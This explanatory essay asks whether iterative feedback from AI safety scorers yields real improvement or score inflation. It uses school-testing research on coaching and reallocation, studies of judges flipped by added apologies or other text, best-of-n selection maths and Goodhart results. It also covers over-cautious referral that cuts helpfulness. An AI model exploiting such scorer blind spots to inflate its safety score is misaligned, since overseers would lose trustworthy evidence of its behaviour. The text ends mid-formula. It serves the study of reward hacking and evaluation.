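# Iterative feedback from safety scorers: real improvement or score inflation

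## What a safety scorer does and what a higher score can mean

A safety scorer is a program that rates how safe an AI system's output is. Some scorers apply fixed rules, and others are AI models themselves. Developers use them to compare systems, to stop harmful answers before they reach anyone, and to improve systems automatically through a feedback loop. In this loop, the scorer rates the system's output, the output or the system is changed to score higher, and the cycle repeats. This can make the system safer, but it can also raise the score while leaving the system much as it was, and anyone who watches only the score can't tell the difference.

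*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind for patients' medical questions. A small language model sorts the question by risk and writes instructions for the answer, for instance that it must not prescribe. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts the answer. A third model then gives the draft two ratings from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for fabricated or illogical claims. If both ratings are 2 or lower, the answer goes to the patient. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini gets feedback and writes a new version under stricter instructions. After three failed attempts, the system blocks the answer and advises the patient to see a professional.

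In one of Nasarian and colleagues' test cases, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The draft lists doses and intervals for two drugs, although the parent hasn't given the child's age or weight, and it scores 4 on both scales. The revision, which scores 2 and 1, advises consulting a professional and adds that over-the-counter medicines may help, depending on age and weight. The researchers planted the bad draft, so the case illustrates the mechanism but not how often such errors occur. The revision removes a real hazard but doesn't give the parent the answer they asked for. Neither scale measures that loss, though the researchers list over-cautious referral among the system's limitations.

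### Kinds of scorer

A rule checker takes an output, or a log of what an AI agent did with its software tools, and returns pass or fail on each written rule. Its verdicts are exact, but they cover only the problems someone wrote a rule for.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples. It receives a piece of text, often together with the user's request, and returns a label or a probability. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three widely available classifiers that return different kinds of output. LlamaGuard returns "safe" or "unsafe", ShieldGemma returns a separate probability for each of four policies, such as harassment and hate speech, and WildGuard returns one judgment on whether the response is harmful and another on whether it is a refusal. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle label, "controversial", for content that reasonable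 policies would treat differently.

A traditional classifier does not take the written safety policy as input, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes. People label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the safe examples from the unsafe ones, which may be the policy or some accident of wording. The Qwen Team guarded against such accidents by training its classifier on matched pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a similarly worded request about making a cake, so that it would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger.

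A language model with a rubric, often called a judge, receives a written policy or list of criteria along with the content, and returns a verdict, usually with reasons. Both ratings in the medical loop come from a scorer of this type. The rubric affects how accurate the judge is. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate rubric for every prompt. Each rubric lists an average of 4.5 specific harms, with exemptions for each, and eight questions on usefulness that count towards a separate score. On 236 responses that people had also labelled, a judge with these rubrics matched the human label 95.34% of the time, compared with 87.29% for the same judge with a general safety instruction. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

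A learned reward model starts from comparisons. People, or another AI model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits a function *r* that gives each answer a number, such that the predicted probability of answer *a* beating answer *b* is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

The finished model receives a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Only differences between these numbers enter the formula, so the scale has no natural zero, and a reward of 3 does not mean "safe". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as compressing truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so very different answers can receive the same number.

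A safety score depends on which scorer produced it, and scorers frequently disagree. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language-model judges rated about 280,000 responses and gave the same label to only about 22% of them. Two of the three were small models, so the figure is a poor guide to how often strong judges would agree. But Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which swapping one scorer for another changed the measured success rate of attacks on a model by nearly 30 percentage points.

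### What a loop can change

The medical loop revises a single answer. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) treats such cycles of drafting, critique and revision as a general class of method. Some rewrite the whole text, while one, called RAIN, returns to an earlier point in a low-scoring draft and continues differently from there. The feedback can be just a number or much more detailed. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), the model that rewrites the text gets a list of which of eight dimensions fell short and why.

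In a variant of this process, the system writes several drafts, say sixteen, the scorer rates them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model receives no feedback and revises nothing, but the scorer still determines which draft the user sees.

A loop can also rewrite something that lasts, such as the standing instructions a model reads before every request, its stored examples and notes, or the program around it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, stresses how much this differs from revising a single answer. A misleading sentence that slips into one answer affects only that answer, but in a shared prompt it can affect a whole class of later ones. The advantage of lasting text is that people can read it, compare versions and undo changes, although it is often hard to foresee how a small edit will affect the model's behaviour.

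Finally, a loop can change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a loop that tries several training recipes and accepts a new version of the model only if its safety score beats the current version's. The new version must also follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the original model. If no candidate qualifies, the loop keeps the current weights and stops. Like prompts, weights persist, but people can't read them as they read written instructions.

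### The parts of a rise in score

Whether a higher score is good news depends on what the score is supposed to indicate. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, call this the target of inference, meaning what people want to draw conclusions about, as opposed to the test they use. For a safety scorer, the target is behaviour that is both safe and useful across the situations that matter. It includes usefulness because otherwise a system that refused every request would be ideal.

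A real gain is an improvement on the target, and it should appear on other sound measures of the target as well. Score inflation, a term from research on school tests, is the part of a rise that improvement on the target does not warrant. Luck accounts for the rest:

**rise in score = real gain + score inflation + chance**

All the terms are in score points, so "real gain" here means the rise that the improvement would have produced by itself.

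Chance affects scores through the sample of test prompts, the randomness in how models write, and the scorer itself. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) checks whether judges give the same verdict when a text is only paraphrased or translated, and finds them least reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced kinds of harm. These random variations average out over many prompts, but inflation doesn't, because it comes from errors that are always in the same direction.

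However, such errors inflate a rise in score only when they grow as the system changes. For instance, a scorer might overrate a cautious tone while the loop makes the tone more cautious. A scorer that rates the system five points too high both before and after the loop still measures the difference correctly.

Nasarian and colleagues report that 99.8% of the medical system's answers met both thresholds on a benchmark of 450 prompts, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone. Chance can explain very little of this 13-point difference, because its standard error is about 1.6 points even if one treats the two runs as separate samples.

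It is much harder to tell how much of those 13 points is real gain and how much is inflation. Only about five of the 450 answers went through revision, so nearly the whole rise came from other parts of the system, chiefly the instructions written before the first draft. Those instructions can forbid diagnosing and prescribing, which the clinical scorer counts as violations. A system could therefore pass either by becoming properly careful or by sending everybody to a doctor. The average clinical-risk rating barely moved, from 2.10 to 2.00, which suggests that many answers were already close to the pass mark. Given one true and one fabricated answer from a test set, the scorer for fabricated claims would rank them correctly only about 77 times in 100. No clinician checked the results. The figures are consistent with either a large or a modest real gain.

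Using four times as many prompts would halve the error due to chance but leave the other two terms unchanged. One observed number can't determine several unknowns, so separating real gain from inflation requires a second measure of the target, one that the loop has not been adjusted to.

A real rise in the score can also have a different cause from the one the designers intended. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied agents that receive a forecast of what their next action will lead to. When the researchers corrupted the forecasts, safety gains could persist. In those cases something other than the content of the predictions was helping, perhaps just the prompt to reconsider. Other loops do seem to depend on the content. In *FormalJudge* (2026), agents revised their actions over three rounds with feedback from a formal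 rule checker, and the safety accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 29.1 points to 99.8%, whereas revision without structured feedback made results worse. Researchers could not distinguish these situations by the final score alone.

The same experiments by Zhao and colleagues show why the target should include usefulness. On a set of digital office tasks, a guardrail that could block actions raised the safety score of an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash from 64.4 to 74.5, but lowered its task-completion score from 85.7 to 77.3. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the safety score rose only from 69.5 to 72.2, and task completion held steady. The first safety gain is nearly four times as large, but whether the first result is better overall depends on how much weight task completion gets.

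### Campbell's law and the comparison with schools

The American social scientist Donald Campbell described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper about the statistics governments use to judge social programmes. His claim, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more a number counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

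School testing is useful evidence here because researchers could check decades of rising scores against independent tests. Koretz and Béguin explain that the usual method compares the trend on a test that carries consequences for schools with the trend on a separate test of similar content that carries few or none. Some studies using this method found very large score inflation. Koretz and Béguin conclude that somebody has to measure the distortion, but not that schools should stop using test results, since a system with distortions can still do more good than harm.

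The comparison is limited because a teacher chooses how to respond to a test. She can work out which topics it favours and drill those, or decide that her pupils need the rest of the subject too. An optimiser, the procedure that picks the changes in a feedback loop, may only keep whatever scored well. Wahi notes that this is enough to make a scorer's mistakes more common in the output, even without any understanding of them. Research on teachers' motives therefore applies poorly to AI systems, and the absence of intent to game a scorer is not evidence that its scores are sound. Checking one measure against another applies much better, because it doesn't depend on intent.

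## What a score leaves out, and how systems fit themselves to it

A second measure can show that a score has drifted from its target, but explaining the drift requires a description of how the score and the target differ. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) developed such a description for school tests in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*, and Koretz and Béguin later restated it in a short mathematical form. It also applies to safety scorers, since it doesn't depend on whether the test-taker is a pupil or a program.

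### Test weights and inference weights

The framework treats a test as a collection of performance elements. An element is anything about a performance that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people want to draw from the score. On a mathematics test, the elements include understanding slope and being comfortable with multiple-choice questions. For a safety scorer, they might include whether an answer leaves out dangerous detail, whether it helps with a harmless request, and how polite it sounds.

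If π₁ to πₙ stand for performance on the elements, the score is some function of them:

score = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

The test weight of an element is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element:

test weight of element i = ∂f/∂πᵢ

An element's weight is the rate at which the score changes when performance on that element changes and performance on the others stays the same. This definition doesn't require the score to be a weighted sum, which is useful because AI scorers rarely work that way. With a pass/fail scorer, an element can have a large weight for answers near the pass mark and almost none for answers far from it. The actual weights depend on what the model reading the rubric responds to, so they can differ from the weights the rubric specifies.

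Each element also has an inference weight, a judgment of how important it is to the target. Koretz and Béguin concede that people usually specify these weights vaguely and incompletely, and that nobody can readily express them mathematically.

Comparing the two weights sorts the elements into three sets:

- Tested elements matter to the target and affect the score, though not always in the right proportion. In one school test, coordinate geometry counted far more than the state's standards warranted, because questions about algebra kept using it incidentally.
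- Implicit elements matter to the target, but the test omits them.
- Irrelevant elements affect the score and have an inference weight of zero. If a test writer always draws lines that slope upwards, skill with upward-sloping lines earns points that say little about understanding lines in general.

A broad target has a very large number of implicit elements. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, reports that over the three years from 2006 to 2008, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered 58% of the state's standards, and the Massachusetts test covered 90%. Even when a test covers a standard, it can leave most of the content untested. Over four years, New York's test had five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them showed four numbers with base 10 and asked for the largest. A pupil could usually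 answer by looking for the biggest raised digit, without knowing what an exponent is. This is why Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that aligning a test with the curriculum does not by itself protect against inflation.

Omissions from a score do little harm when nobody is under pressure to raise it. Pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the rest, so a sample of questions can represent the whole subject. Under pressure, performance on the tested part can rise without the rest improving, and the sample is then no longer representative. The test designer E. F. Lindquist predicted in 1951 that the widespread, continued use of a test would tend to weaken its correlation with what it was supposed to measure. Similarly, a safety scorer may agree with human ratings before a feedback loop starts, but the loop then changes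 the answers, and that agreement may not hold for the new ones.

Test makers could vary their questions more, but similar questions cost less to write and make results easier to compare from year to year. Neal (2013) points out in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that the design features that make measurement reliable also give teachers an opportunity to coach. A safety team faces much the same choice. If it keeps its prompts and rubric fixed, it can compare versions of a system precisely, but it also gives the feedback loop a fixed set of details to fit.

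### Ways to raise a score

Teachers can respond to a test by spending more time on instruction, working harder or finding better methods. Koretz expects all of these to produce real gains in achievement, at least up to a point. Some teachers cheat instead, for example by correcting pupils' answers, which raises scores without teaching pupils anything. Reallocation and coaching are harder to evaluate.

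Reallocation means moving effort from parts of the target that the test omits or gives little weight to parts it emphasises. It can be good if the material that gains time is more important than the material that loses it, but it inflates scores when the neglected material matters too. Economists describe a version of this in employment, where paying people for the measurable part of a job can lead them to neglect the rest. Koretz cites many studies in which teachers cut back on untested content, and research showing larger gains on material that had carried more weight in earlier years.

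Coaching means fitting performance to incidental details of the test. Koretz's example uses the Pythagorean theorem, under which the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest side. Test writers like whole-number answers, and few small triangles give them, so one preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the common ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who has memorised them can see that shorter sides of 6 and 8 go with a longest side of 10. The same pupil is stuck if the shorter sides are 4 and 5, because the answer is the square root of 41, so a correct answer on the test doesn't show that the pupil can use the theorem.

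Reallocation and coaching inflate scores in different ways. After reallocation, the test can still measure each tested element correctly. Pupils who drilled percentages really are better at percentages, and the error arises only when people take the total score as a measure of the whole subject. Coaching makes the measurement of the element itself wrong. Testing neglected content therefore counters reallocation, while varying the form of the questions counters coaching. Researchers later used both ideas to design audit items.

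Scoring guides make both possible. Koretz and Béguin quote a teacher on working under one: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) also reports that pass marks encourage some teachers to concentrate on "bubble kids", the pupils close to the threshold, because moving them across it raises the school's rating most. The effect on pupils' achievement is unclear. Using a feedback loop to maximise the share of answers that pass a safety threshold creates a similar incentive. Slightly improving ten borderline answers so that they pass raises that share, but making the most dangerous answer much less dangerous doesn't if it still fails.

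An AI system faces trade-offs too, although it has no school timetable to divide up. Training it on more varied harmful requests, or giving it a better way to recognise them, corresponds to more work and better methods. Making it more likely to refuse is closer to reallocation, since it will probably withhold more dangerous detail but answer fewer harmless questions. Adding a stock warning to every answer is coaching, and altering the scorer or its records would be cheating.

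### A worked example

Suppose a scorer gives equal weight to withholding harmful detail and to including a warning phrase. The people who rely on it care about withholding harmful detail but not about the phrase. They also want the system to answer harmless requests and to behave consistently when users reword a request. Both the score and the target, which represents what these people want, are weighted sums of performance on each element, measured from 0 to 1.

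| Element | Test weight | Inference weight | Before | After | Change in score | Change in target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful detail withheld | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Consistency under rewording | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning phrase present | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | +0.45 | −0.01 |

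The score more than doubles, from 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85. The target falls from 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.67 to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, so the system has become slightly worse.

The warning phrase accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45-point rise in the score and adds nothing to the target, so that part of the rise is coaching. The system also withholds more harmful detail, a real improvement that the scorer measures correctly and that adds 0.05 to both the score and the target. But the system now answers fewer harmless requests, which lowers the target by 0.06 and doesn't change the score. Consistency happens to stay the same, but it could have collapsed without affecting the score.

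Even if the warning phrase had stayed at 0.2, the score would have risen from 0.40 to 0.45 while the target fell from 0.67 to 0.66. Reallocation alone can move the score and the target in opposite directions, even when the scorer correctly measures everything it covers. A team that discovered the useless phrase and stopped rewarding it would be misled much less, but would still get the direction of the change wrong.

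Whether the system got worse depends on the inference weights. Withholding improves by 0.1 and helpfulness falls by 0.2, so the target rises only if withholding counts for more than twice as much as helpfulness. With inference weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the target would rise from 0.64 to 0.66. Reasonable people could choose either set of weights. But even if only withholding counted, the target would improve by just 0.10, while the score rose by 0.45.

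### What safety judges respond to

Real scorers don't come with a table of test weights, but researchers can estimate a weight by changing one element of an answer, keeping the rest the same, and scoring the answer again. If the changed element doesn't affect safety, any systematic shift in the verdicts is an error. Several recent studies have done this with apologies, tone and format.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language-model judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one experiment, they asked the judges whether an answer or a copy of it with an apology added at the start was safer. The right response is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of 97% for the copy with the apology, Command R had a net preference of 49% against it, and Command R Plus rated nearly every pair a tie.

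The 97% figure doesn't show that apologies dominate the judge's assessment of safety, because even a slight preference can settle every comparison when two answers are otherwise identical. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's other experiment gives a better sense of how much weight apologies carry. They compared answers from two different models and added the apology to one model's answers, which moved that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the two answers mattered more, shifting win rates by up to 29 points, whereas longer wording with the same meaning moved them by less than 2.5 points.

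The judges matched the majority of three human raters between 62% and 71% of the time, but those that matched more often were not reliably better at resisting these effects. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest this is because models often apologise when they refuse dangerous requests. If most of the safe answers in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can do well on it by recognising apologies. A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

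These judges are now old. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on eight scorers, including newer ones. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals and added fixed text before or after each one, leaving the reply unchanged. They also measured how often judges gave different results on identical input, to separate random variation from the effect of the added text.

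Most of the judges were barely affected, but a few had major weaknesses. One addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", although this judge contradicted itself on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. The same addition changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4, a classifier designed for filtering, had a different weakness, which affected 12.3% of its correct verdicts on harmful replies. No addition affected gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts more than the judge's ordinary inconsistency did.

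The additions with the largest effects changed the tone but also made a new claim, so a critic could say that the judge was responding to content, though the harmful material was still there in full. Additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and no more than 0.6% for any other language-model judge. This suggests that tone alone has little effect on most current judges.

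Scoring the same answer repeatedly does little to correct a blind spot. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the worst flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Switching to a shorter rubric, with instructions to grade only usable harmful content, lowered the same model's rate to 1.7%. The original rubric already included an instruction to grade content and not tone, so the weights a judge applies can differ greatly from those written in its rubric.

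*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how safety judges respond when the style of a whole answer changes. A language model rewrote 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. In the least favourable style, one classifier missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%. ShieldGemma missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. LLaMA Guard missed no more harmful answers than before but flagged more harmless ones. The test included only 50 harmful answers, so the largest increase amounts to 12 answers and the exact figures are uncertain. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. Deliberate attacks were more serious, causing some judges to miss every harmful answer.

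Studies differ on how much paraphrasing changes scorers' verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six versions of three safety classifiers. Paraphrasing reversed fewer than 1% of their confident "safe" labels but between 36% and 75% of their confident "unsafe" ones. Several of the "unsafe" percentages are round numbers such as 50, 60 and 75, which may mean that the group contained few texts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much less sensitivity in guards that monitor AI agents. Compared with a placebo condition, rewording instructions in English raised the rate of changed verdicts by at most 1.4 percentage points for general-purpose models and 3.5 points for purpose-built guards. Translation had a larger effect on every guard that showed any change. A loop that only rephrases English text may therefore gain little from some scorers, but each one has to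 be tested.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found judges least reliable on subjective criteria, and its results show they were much more consistent on visible features. It measured agreement across translations with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five of the six judges scored at least 0.66 when asked whether advice in fields such as finance contained enough warnings. When asked whether the advice was safe, none of the five judges with a computable value scored above 0.58, and one scored only 0.09. Part of this gap is a statistical artefact, because the judges called nearly all the answers safe or nearly all unsafe, which makes the statistic unreliable. Still, a designer who wants consistent scores has a reason to ask about visible features such as warnings, which a system can easily add.

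The weights also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that switching between judge prompts with the same meaning could shift the measured share of harmful answers by more than 20 percentage points. A team that edits its judge's prompt between the first and last rounds of a loop can therefore produce a large apparent gain without changing the system.

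Scorers also make errors that count against a system. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) altered the internal signals of language models to weaken their refusals. Strong alterations produced incoherent text, which a safety judge often labelled unsafe even though it gave no meaningful help with anything harmful. Luo and colleagues therefore counted an answer as harmful only if it was also coherent, and checked their main results with a second judge. *SelfGuard* (2026), a detector for combined images and text, flagged about 18% of harmless inputs that contained alarming words.

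Errors of this kind can also inflate a rise in score. If a loop makes a system's broken sentences fluent, a judge that had wrongly scored them as harmful will now score the system as safer. The final score may be more accurate than the first, but the rise overstates how much safer the system has become. If the system avoids alarming words, the effect could be the same, and the system could become less helpful to people with legitimate questions about poisons or self-harm.

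*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels, covering several models and kinds of attack, and found that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance, much worse than their developers' validation results would suggest. The researchers had collected human labels only for answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many easy cases, so the result doesn't mean that judges are guessing on ordinary answers. But it shows that a judge's accuracy on one model's answers may not carry over to another's, and a feedback loop that changes a model's style creates a similar shift in the answers being judged.

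The flip rates give a rough idea of how much a fixed phrase could inflate a score. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers are harmful and a judge flags all 20. If adding a phrase to every answer flips 19.9% of those verdicts, the share rated safe rises from 80% to about 84%. At a flip rate of 2.1%, it rises by less than half a percentage point. However, Zhou and colleagues wrote their nine additions in advance and did not tune them to a particular judge. A feedback loop can try many variations and keep the ones that score highest.

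## How repetition turns scorer errors into apparent gains

A feedback loop that produces many versions and keeps the one with the highest score tends to keep versions that the scorer overrates. This effect is easiest to calculate for best-of-*n*, which writes *n* drafts and returns the highest-scoring one.

### Choosing the best of several drafts

Suppose every draft has a true quality Q, meaning its performance on the target in score points, and the scorer adds an error E:

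S = Q + E

Assume that Q and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0. A draft can then score highly because it is good, because the scorer overrates it, or through a mixture of the two. On average, quality and error contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations):

average quality of drafts with score s = s × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

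Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity. Best-of-*n* looks only at scores, so the identity holds for the winning draft too, whatever its score. Averaging over all possible winners gives

expected gain in quality = expected gain in score × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)),

where both gains are relative to returning a single draft.

Suppose quality and scorer error are independent and normally distributed across 16 drafts, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top-scoring draft raises the score by about 2.50. On average, half of that increase, about 1.25, is better quality, and the rest is scorer error.

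If the error instead has a standard deviation of 2, the scores have a standard deviation of √5, and the expected rise is about 3.95. Only a fifth of that rise, or 0.79, comes from quality. Quality therefore improves less with the worse scorer, even though the score rises more.

A perfect scorer would have raised quality by 1.77. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, a 2026 paper on choosing among generated videos, proves that in this model selection recovers a fraction of the achievable gain equal to the correlation between score and quality, for any number of drafts. The correlations here are 0.71 and 0.45, so even the second scorer is worth using, as long as nobody reads a rise in its score as an equal rise in quality.

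Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. The winner therefore tends to overpay even when the estimates are unbiased on average.

A constant offset cancels out when a rise in score is calculated. Wahi points out that it doesn't harm selection either, because it leaves the ranking of the drafts unchanged. It does matter when a loop compares scores with a fixed pass mark, because the extra points let worse answers through. If the offset applies only to some drafts, such as those that begin with an apology, selection will favour those drafts.

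### Errors that rescoring removes and errors that it doesn't

The calculation is the same whatever causes the error, but the remedy depends on whether the error is random or would recur if the scorer rated the same draft again.

In the example with equal standard deviations, if the error is entirely random, scoring the winning draft a second time gives an average of 1.25 instead of 2.50. If the error is entirely repeatable, the second score is 2.50 again, and the agreement looks reassuring even though an average of 1.25 points is still error.

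Averaging several ratings of each draft before choosing also helps only with random error. With an error standard deviation of 2, four ratings per draft reduce the variance of a random error from 4 to 1, which raises the gain in quality from 0.79 to 1.25 but requires 64 ratings instead of 16. If the error is repeatable, the extra ratings change nothing, which is why taking the majority of three verdicts barely helped GPT-4o-mini against the added phrase that misled it most.

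Majority voting can make a harmful draft more likely to pass. If a judge passes a particular harmful draft 60% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts passes it about 65% of the time. Each draft has its own tendency to pass, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats repeated verdicts on the same draft as dependent. Voting lowers the proportion of good drafts among those that pass if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones.

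### Rare but very large errors

When a scorer's errors are normally distributed, generating more drafts always improves quality somewhat. With other kinds of error, more drafts can lower it. For example, a scorer might rate 999 out of 1,000 drafts perfectly and overrate the remaining one by 10 points, regardless of its quality. Across all drafts, its scores would have a correlation of 0.95 with quality, so it would do very well in validation. The table compares this scorer with the two from the earlier example.

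| Drafts | Normal error, SD 1: score gain | Quality gain | Normal error, SD 2: score gain | Quality gain | Rare 10-point error: score gain | Quality gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.89 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 3.21 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 7.68 | 1.37 |

With 16 drafts, the scorer with the rare error is by far the best of the three. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the error. That draft then gets the top score almost regardless of how good it is, so quality falls while the score more than doubles.

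*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out the general case. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors follow a normal distribution, which has light tails, a very high score most likely comes from a good draft that the scorer also overrates somewhat. When errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a draft of ordinary quality that the scorer overrates enormously.

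Kwa and colleagues prove two results about a loop that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. If the error is independent of quality, its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality falls back to its starting level even as scores keep rising.

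The same logic applies when answers are either safe or unsafe. Suppose both kinds are equally common, safe answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 is more than twice as likely to be safe as unsafe, but one that scores 4 is about six times as likely to be unsafe as safe. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that when wrong answers have the heavier tail, best-of-*n* converges to the worst outcome as *n* grows, even if right answers usually score higher. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes this as a competition between the highest score among the right answers and the highest among the wrong ones.

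There is little evidence on whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. When Kwa and colleagues had a reward model rate 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for text with very high scores, but found only modest scores on extremely improbable text. These results suggest that the scores are light-tailed, which in turn suggests that the errors are too. However, the tests covered only two reward models, both now old, and Kwa and colleagues think future scorers could behave differently.

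They also doubt that real errors are independent of quality. If they are independent, selection can't push average quality below its starting level, because a better draft is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. But if the scorer most overrates the worst drafts, selection can lower average quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a case in which raising the score makes the outcome arbitrarily bad, even though the errors average zero. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the link between error and quality matters as well as the weight of the tail.

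Many safety scorers return only a verdict or a rating from 1 to 5, which limits the size of any single error, but repeated attempts still make it more likely that an unsafe answer passes by mistake. Suppose only 5% of drafts for a difficult prompt are safe, and the scorer passes 95% of safe drafts and 10% of unsafe ones. A system that writes one draft and blocks it if it fails will deliver a safe answer 4.75% of the time and an unsafe one 9.5% of the time. If the system can write up to 20 independent drafts and deliver the first that passes, the share of such prompts with a passing answer rises from 14% to 95%. But users then receive an unsafe answer 64% of the time and a safe one 32% of the time.

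In this example, two thirds of passing drafts are unsafe, and further attempts don't change that proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* explains that if wrong acceptances are rare, an imperfect scorer gives almost the same results as a perfect one over a few attempts, but over many attempts those errors limit the success rate. The limit is lowest on prompts where safe drafts are rarest, which are also the prompts that a loop will retry most often.

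### How far selection moves a system

Researchers often measure optimisation by how much it changes a system's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It takes each output that the new system produces, calculates the logarithm of how much more likely that output has become, and averages the results. For best-of-*n*, it obeys a simple bound:

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

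With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.84 for 16 drafts and 5.91 for 1,000, so selecting from more drafts moves a system slowly. For years, researchers treated this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as drafts are added. The expression is accurate when every output is very unlikely, as with long free text, but it could be far off for a model that nearly always gives the same stock refusal.

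Wahi connects this distance to scorer error. He defines the proxy gap of a system π as its average score minus its average true performance, both on the same scale:

g(π) = average score of π − average true performance of π

The gap g(π) is the score of a system π minus its performance. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the sign differs between papers.) A scorer may already overrate the starting system π₀, so the relevant quantity for a loop is the change in the gap, g(π) − g(π₀). This equals the rise in score minus the rise in performance, which is score inflation once chance has averaged out.

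If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, and d is the divergence from the starting system, then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2).

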